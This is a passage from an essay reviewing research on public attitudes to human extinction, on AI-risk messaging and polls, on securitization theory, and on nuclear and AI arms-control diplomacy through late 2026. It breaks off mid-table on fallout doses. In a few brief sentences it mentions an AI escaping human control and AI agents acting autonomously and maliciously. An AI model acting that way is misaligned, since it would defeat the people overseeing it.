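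The paper reports 2,507 participants across its British, American and student samples, but the sample sizes it gives for the individual studies don't add up to that number. The counts in the table are safer to use.

Parfit's prediction was right for all three samples. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims, and that they overlook the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. They also conclude that beliefs about the quality of the future matter, since telling participants that the future would be very good had the largest effect.

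The zebra result supports the first inference, suggesting that people can see the loss of a species as more than the deaths of its members, but less readily when the dead are human. The sterilisation result is weaker, because the American increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.059). This version also removes the deaths without making the end of the species the only harm, since infertility is a personal misfortune for many people and four in five are already infertile in the middle outcome.

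It is harder to say whether people "overlook" the future. Participants who read the prompt are reminded of the future, but they also learn that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. Anyone who had assumed that the survivors were doomed would then have a good reason to change their answer. Even with the prompt, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Someone with a person-affecting view would give the same answer, so it need not be an oversight.

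The researchers suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers to puzzles were more likely to hold this view, with odds ratios of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States. But the puzzles have correct answers, and philosophers who have reflected on extinction for years still disagree about it.

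The people devoted to reducing existential risk came from an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Many had probably met Parfit's argument before, so it isn't clear from the result whether they joined the cause because they already judged extinction this way or learned to do so after joining. Either way, the word "extinction" means more to them than to most of the public, and a writer from this group may think that a short warning conveys the loss of the whole future. The Statement on AI Risk, for example, doesn't mention the future, so it is more like the control version than the one with the very good future.

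### A priority, but not the highest one

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked why people who think extinction bad don't give its prevention a higher priority, rather than repeating the 80% comparison. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66–70% thought extinction within the next century would be bad, 7–9% thought it would be good, and the rest chose "neither good nor bad". A higher share chose "bad" in the earlier survey, perhaps because it offered only "bad" and "not bad".

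Participants also rated reasons why extinction would be bad, and they rated three as strongest: the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the deaths, so people do accept a version of the loss claim when it is listed for them. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports a first study in which people preferred a long, thinly populated human history, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. This preference resembles Johann Frick's view that humanity's survival has value apart from the welfare of its members.

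People give extinction risk a higher priority when asked about it alone than when they have to rank it against other issues. In 2022, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In 2024, a different group of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average. It ranked below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

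The low rank people give extinction does not seem to come from a belief that it is almost impossible. The median American put its chance this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, compared with 6% from experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before extinction became the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

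The researchers then tried to change these judgments in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. To make the much larger stakes of extinction obvious, they had half the participants first consider a risk to a city of one million people and state how likely the city's destruction would have to be to become society's highest priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants chose between spending on extinction risks and on five other issues, this half's answers hardly differed from the other half's (0.64 against 0.54, on a scale from −3 to +3).

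In another experiment with 568 Americans, some participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The training didn't change their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so fewer of them thought the risk was high enough to be the top priority.

The two experiments also had different baselines. Without any intervention, participants leaned slightly towards extinction risks in the first (+0.54) and slightly towards other issues in the second (−0.68), though both experiments offered nearly the same choices. Participants in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. If that explains the difference, a vivid reminder shifts priorities more than an argument about numbers does, but the researchers didn't design the experiments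 to test this.

The evidence on these questions is thin. ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes an American research project that began in May 2025, calls the scientific literature "scanty". The project plans nationally representative surveys and tests of risk messages, whereas most of the findings above come from people paid to answer online questionnaires.

### "Mankind", numbing and personal danger

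The 1955 Manifesto suggested that the word "mankind" is too abstract to move people. The closest recent test of this idea is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by campaigners who want more public pressure for AI regulation. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

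Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people don't reject every message about mass death.

This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it. The signatories wanted to describe one danger as a threat both to mankind and to your family, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers. Participants may have passed over extinction because it sounded abstract or seemed unlikely, or because losing a job seemed more urgent. There were also only three messages per theme, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. The study measured which messages people found compelling,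 not whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician.

The campaigners partly attribute the poor result to people engaging more easily with information that relates to themselves, which is close to what the signatories believed. But they also cite research suggesting that people become defensive when reminded of their own death. The first explanation is a reason to make the danger personal, while the second implies that doing so could make people turn away. Bertrand Russell's sentence about individuals and their loved ones dying in agony makes the danger personal and also reminds readers of their own death. Only a test that held the danger constant could show which effect is stronger.

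They also consider an obvious counterexample, the television film *The Day After* (1983), which depicted a nuclear war and raised public concern about it. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, the same words about humanity could move people in one decade but not in another.

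The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that compassion does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even fade as the number rises, which he calls psychic numbing. In a 2007 experiment he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people could give part of a $5 payment to charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Later work has cast doubt on the size of this effect. A 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.05 between describing a single victim and helping, and a replication of the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people found no support for the effect.

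Research on identification with all humanity suggests that "mankind" is less abstract for some people than for others. In 2012 Sam McFarland and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how close people feel to their community, their compatriots and people all over the world. Those who identified more with people everywhere tended to care more about human rights and humanitarian relief. This correlation doesn't show that a speaker can create the attitude by using the word "humanity".

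Neither line of research concerns extinction. A donor who reads about hunger in Mali is thinking about strangers, whereas someone who reads that everyone may die is among the possible victims. Numbing towards other people's suffering might therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to extinction risk. The experiment that began with a city of one million tested a related idea on extinction. A comparison of scale changed the threshold people stated but not what they wanted to fund.

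### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that warnings about AI attract too much attention. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that focusing on existential threats distracts from things that matter now. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather discuss misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that the warnings help technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee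 would not rule out catastrophe, however.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn these complaints into an explicit argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.
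- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it distracts from anything.

The paper finds the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply, but the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply, and could explain the growth in warnings too. Executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, but so did many academics with no company to promote. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Though the paper doesn't make this point, Nick Clegg said that current problems deserved full attention when he was Meta's president of global affairs, so at least one large technology company was dismissing the warnings rather than profiting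 from them.

This verdict rests mostly on examples, some of which could also support the critics. California's legislators spent time on the bill before the governor vetoed it, which is the kind of use of time the critics object to. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. This shows that present harms still received attention, but work on them might have received more money without the competition. The philosophers accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data might do little against an AI that escapes human control. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence.

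In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price answers *Nature* using the principles of risk management. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a rough comparison, he takes commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and proposes that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the human species. On this view, people who dismiss the danger need to be far more certain than people who raise it.

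A critic could object that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a bad enough result. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't determine how to divide a limited budget. He acknowledges that time and money are finite and recommends studying present and future risks together.

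In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about existential risk crowd out concern about present harms. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

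Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If these headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen.

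| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since some results will look significant by chance when researchers test many. Only the −0.42 result supports the critics, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought that immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

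These results count strongly against the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence against distraction as Mitchell or the *Nature* editorial describes it. The main questions did not make participants choose between the two kinds of risk, so they could raise every rating at once. Newspaper editors and legislatures do have to choose, because space on the front page and time in a session are limited. The participants also answered just after reading a handful of headlines, and their opinions at that moment are very little guide to which research gets funded or which laws pass. Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the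 expense of alertness to present problems".

### What polls on AI and extinction ask

Public polls show the same difference between rating concerns separately and choosing among them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the researchers behind the message test, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In answer to separate questions, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls. By these figures, about as many people worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs. Yet jobs easily beat existential risk when people had to pick one message over another, and the public ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and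 unemployment.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used the Statement on AI Risk as a survey question for the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. They compared the answers with those from two earlier surveys that used the same sentence. They also adapted a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
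|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| The same | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% agreed |
| The same | 89 people before the Harvard talk, March 2026 | 93% agreed |
| Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16% |
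| The same, assuming that companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" | 89 people before the Harvard talk, March 2026 | Median answer 40–60% |

The priority question had identical wording each time, so the gap between 40% and 93% must come from who answered, when and in what setting. The talk presented the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical. The three groups also differ too much to show a trend over time. The 70% among voters is the most informative of the three figures, but it comes from 2023. It also measures agreement that the risk of extinction should be *a* priority, and most people will say that of many things.

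The probability question changed, so someone who expects governments to step in could give 5% to the researchers' version and a much higher number to the version that rules out intervention. Neither version measures belief in extinction alone, because both also include permanent disempowerment.

After the talk, the audience's median answer rose to the 60–80% range, and agreement with the priority sentence rose to 96%. The change depended on how much people already knew. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. A moderator presented counterarguments, but the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study, and some listeners may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Kestin and Soares asked the follow-up questions right after the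 event, so they could not tell whether the new estimates lasted.

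## What governments did after such warnings

Governments' actions are a harder test than survey answers of the claim that everyone shares an interest in acting. People can tell a survey that preventing extinction should be a priority without giving anything up, but a government that stops building a weapon loses something it values and may regret it if its rival continues.

### Macrosecuritization

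In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed a theory of securitization. In this theory, a speaker with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or whatever else the audience wants to protect. If the audience agrees, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as detention without trial. The theory is about how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat, not whether the threat is real. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on AI policy, gives an example. If pollution from a coal plant killed ten people a year across the border, nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five, bombing the launch site would be a real option.

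Buzan and Wæver extended securitization theory in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that macrosecuritization organises many smaller security concerns around one overarching threat. The threatened party can be humanity, but also the West, socialism or Islam. During the Cold War, governments on both sides treated local conflicts as parts of one global struggle, so macrosecuritization in this broad sense can also worsen rivalry.

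The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, studied why states so often fail to act on warnings that humanity as a whole is under threat. His answer, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is that nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. He defined a great power as a state that could endanger humanity by itself, and counted only China, Russia and the United States.

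According to Sears, leaders hear two competing arguments about a dangerous technology, one that it threatens everyone and states must restrain themselves together, and the other that a rival threatens the nation and the nation must get ahead. Which argument prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can persuade the government, and what leaders believe. Attempts to protect humanity fail when leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

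This explanation could become circular if a researcher infers from an arms race alone that the national story prevailed. Sears's three conditions help avoid this, because a historian can look for them in the record before considering the outcome.

Sears examined ten cases, and *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four of them as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, count no successes for nuclear weapons or climate change. The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as success. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but the largest arsenals could still kill billions.

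Of these threats, the ozone hole required the least sacrifice from governments. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for these chemicals, which, unlike nuclear weapons, no state relied on to deter an enemy. Governments also had a domestic reason to act, because a thinner ozone layer meant more skin cancer among their own citizens.

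### Nuclear arms control

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy nine years before the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that delegates had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic materials and inspect for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. Either order would have left one side vulnerable, so the plan could have failed even if both governments had believed the warning.

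According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control of nuclear weapons, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Deudney (2024) describes how a few great powers instead mobilised rapidly around the new weapons, even though a large nuclear war could end the human species.

The signatories of the Manifesto wanted states to renounce war. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the much more limited Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

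Scientists had campaigned publicly for a test ban. In 1958 Linus Pauling, one of the Manifesto's signatories, gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis measured radioactive strontium from the tests in baby teeth. People could support the campaign without believing that a war would end the species, because fallout from the tests was already reaching children.

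The Pugwash Conferences worked in private. At a meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, nicknamed "black boxes", to record underground explosions. These would reduce the need for foreign inspectors, whom the Soviet government regarded as spies. In December Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they left underground tests out of the treaty. Pugwash's most traceable contribution was therefore to the negotiations for a complete ban, which governments failed to reach. Its scientists also kept technical discussions going when official talks stalled.

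Several other explanations for the treaty are at least as good. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders in October 1962. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground. A ban would also make it harder for other states to develop a bomb. France and China, which still wanted to test in the atmosphere, refused to sign. The United States conducted most of its roughly 1,050 tests after the treaty.

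In a June 1963 speech announcing new talks in Moscow, Kennedy reminded Americans that they and the Russians breathed the same air and that "we are all mortal". But he had already decided to seek an agreement. Appealing to common humanity may have helped him win support at home without having changed his own mind.

Later agreements also left a good deal out:

| Agreement | What parties gave up | What they kept or avoided |
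|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most members gave up the option of nuclear weapons | Five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and promised to negotiate on disarmament |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide defences against long-range missiles | The missiles themselves |
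| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Longer-range missiles, and those on ships and aircraft |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is probably the best evidence of Pugwash's influence. In the 1960s American physicists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that a shield against missiles would lead the other side to build more of them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this idea when American officials raised it in 1967, because he thought defensive weapons saved lives. Five years later his government accepted strict limits on missile defenses. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives Soviet scientists and their foreign contacts part of the credit. But the Soviet Union also wanted to avoid an expensive competition in a technology where the Americans were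 strong. The physicists' argument was also about national security, since they said a shield would make the country that built it less safe.

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons, but not all of them complied. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme.

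In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him, though his country could also no longer afford the arms race. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the 1985 statement in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert.

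### Why the bomb stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work, examines why states still have nuclear weapons. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time many people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects and hardest afterwards.

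Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer but much worse when they happen. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president faces a risk of about 8% over eight years in office, but the risk over a century is 63%. The living get most of the benefit and pass much of the danger to later generations, who will have the same reason to pass it on. If so, governments may be acting sensibly for their current citizens, and heeding a warning about the species would mean acting for people who can't vote yet.

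Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds the idea of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. If a government sees its arsenal as part of its standing in the world, disarming could weaken that sense even if no enemy attacked.

### The humanitarian campaign

From about 2010, the Red Cross, a coalition of campaign groups and several governments took another approach, asking what a nuclear explosion would do to people in a particular place and who would treat the wounded. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014, where doctors and survivors of nuclear bombings and tests gave evidence. The chair of the first conference concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after even one detonation. That conclusion did not depend on climate models or on whether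 people elsewhere survived.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty prohibits states from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires them to help victims and clean up contaminated land under their control. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by 2025.

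Campaigners for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons still warned of a threat to humanity as a whole. The treaty's preamble mentions "grave implications for human survival" alongside the suffering of survivors and the harm to indigenous peoples. But the campaigners put the victims first, which gave states without nuclear weapons a reason to speak as more than bystanders.

Some of the countries that joined had direct experience of the weapons:

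- Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests
- Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested hydrogen bombs
- South Africa, which had built six bombs and dismantled them

None of the nine nuclear-armed states joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Neither did any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia, all of which rely on American nuclear protection. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the treaty ignored the need for deterrence. Most states in Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia had already renounced nuclear weapons through regional treaties, so the new one required them to give up little.

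Japan has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons because it depends on American deterrence against its neighbours. Survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki were central to the campaign for the treaty, and the Japanese public knows as much as any about what the bomb does to a city. This makes Japan the strongest counterexample to the view that governments respond when campaigns put victims first. The Marshall Islands, where the 1954 test took place, voted for the treaty but had not signed it by 2025. One of its concerns was that the treaty places much of the responsibility for victims and contaminated land on the affected country.

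The campaign produced a comprehensive legal ban on nuclear weapons within a few years, which decades of warnings about human extinction had not done. It did not persuade any government that relied on the weapons to stop doing so. Its supporters hope that the ban will gradually stigmatize nuclear weapons, as the 1997 treaty on landmines did for mines. But the established stigma against mines did not stop Finland, Poland and the Baltic states from announcing in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

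### AI from Bletchley to Shenzhen

Warnings about AI reached governments quickly. In September 2023, less than four months after the Statement on AI Risk was published, the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated its wording at the United Nations. That November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not extinction. The signatories promised research and further meetings but accepted no limits on what AI systems anyone could build.

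That consensus did not last long. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Legal measures went further than diplomacy, though they mostly addressed other risks. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the European Union's AI Act does not directly address extinction, although it requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically address extinction either. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act. They base this duty on each person's right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for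 delay when harm could be irreversible. If courts accepted this argument, someone could object to a threat to humanity because it endangers their own life. But courts would still have to decide how much precaution is enough, and few governments let courts control their strategic programmes.

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they warned of a risk to all. The council can impose binding duties on states, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto them. By Sears's account, the council has the same weakness as the world outside it because it depends on agreement among these powers.

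That same week Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology. The White House said they had also agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials now use the term for AI in general, not only for AI far beyond human ability, so a "super intelligence" agreement may have nothing to do with the systems that most worry people who warn of extinction.

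On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force. All its parties are American, so it can't show whether rival states will jointly restrain themselves.

On 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that US and Chinese officials would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, and would alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say in his remarks whether the alert channel was working yet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted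 to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also recalls that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. As an example of what the leaders had in mind, Bessent told CNBC that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. But at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the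 technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The closest precedent for the AI channel between the United States and China is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets rivals avoid a war that neither wants while they continue to compete. The AI channel could help in the same way, especially if an AI system attacks another country's computers without orders. But neither government has agreed to train fewer or weaker models. China bears the largest sacrifice, which the United States imposes by withholding chips.

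It's also unclear how much the warnings contributed to the talks about incidents. By September 2026 officials had seen AI agents act autonomously and maliciously, and both governments had a trade truce to protect. Either reason could have led to the talks even if no one involved was thinking about extinction.

### How a threat to humanity becomes a reason to lead

A government warned that AI could be powerful enough to endanger everyone also learns that AI could be powerful enough to defeat a rival. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,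 and that American leaders could therefore help to create the competitor they fear.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in national terms in a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". He acknowledged that superintelligence could be dangerous, but the scenario that worried him most was China stealing the technology. He wanted the United States to win the race to build it. The word counts are consistent with that aim, though they prove little by themselves.

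Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations mostly presented AI as a possible threat to all humanity. Some government documents described adversaries and called for urgent measures, while others, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, described risks that regulators could manage. The researchers favour the second approach because they expect it to support more durable cooperation. Their method can't show that calmer language leads to better agreements, because it examines only how institutions talk, and a government that already wants to cooperate may talk more calmly for that reason.

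*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combines the two concerns. Hendrycks directs the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They list rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as three threats to national security. They argue that a country endangers every country if it loses control of its AI, and endangers its rivals' survival if it keeps control and gains overwhelming power. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their adaptation of nuclear deterrence, on this reasoning.

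The rest of their strategy includes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and strengthening American industry and armed forces. One stated aim is to keep the Western world at the forefront. The strategy treats the danger of losing control, which in 2023 was a reason for everyone to act together, as one part of a plan for competing safely.

Under Sears's theory, this would be a case of the national story prevailing, but the strategy is still meant to restrain states. It is aimed at leaders who care only about their own country, which may be more realistic than asking them to care about the species. Its weakness is that deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. A government could therefore attack a harmless data centre or fail to notice a dangerous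 one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same national interest to argue against racing at all. A state that fell behind might feel justified in attacking, and spies could steal the leading state's model anyway. So national security can be a reason to accelerate or not to, depending on whether leaders believe they can win and keep their lead. Appeals to humanity rarely address that belief, but the physicists who argued against missile defences in the 1960s did so directly.

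### A world without the warning

Historians can't measure the Manifesto's effect because they can't observe what would have happened if Russell had stayed silent in 1955. The world may have avoided nuclear war since then partly because of him, deterrence or luck. Sears's theory has the same problem, because even a failed attempt to protect humanity may have prevented something worse.

Warnings also tend to come at frightening moments. The hydrogen bomb test of 1954 prompted Russell's broadcast but also alarmed governments directly, so either the broadcast or the test itself could explain a later change in policy. Historians can use memoirs and archives to learn what leaders read and when they changed their minds, but leaders have reasons to recall their concern for humanity and leave out budgetary motives.

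Comparisons within a case help a little. Austria and France had the same humanitarian evidence, but only Austria joined the ban. The superpowers gave up tests in the atmosphere but kept testing underground. In both comparisons, governments accepted limits that required little sacrifice and rejected those that required more. This is good evidence that warning of a threat to humanity is not enough to make a state give up a weapon it relies on, but it doesn't show whether the states that did give something up would have done so without the warning.

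## Critical studies of who "humanity" includes

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto mentions the Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout from a nuclear explosion in March 1954, and even their catch of fish. It doesn't mention the Marshall Islanders, although the same explosion exposed about ten times as many of them.

Some historians, literary scholars and political theorists see a pattern of omission in talk of threats to "humanity". They argue that such talk can hide who is most exposed, who caused the danger, which peoples have already gone through something similar, and whose values define the loss. These critics mostly work by reading texts closely, which is a good way to find what a writer left out but can't establish whether the omission changed anybody's decisions.

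### The islanders the Manifesto left out

The wind carried fallout from the hydrogen bomb at Bikini east over several inhabited atolls. The table gives later estimates of the external radiation dose, in milligray, for the people the fallout reached.

| Group | People | External dose (milligray) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | 2,860 |
| Rongelap | 64 | 1,600 |
| American servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 940 |
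| Ailinginae | 18 | 470 |
| Utirik | 157 | 130 |

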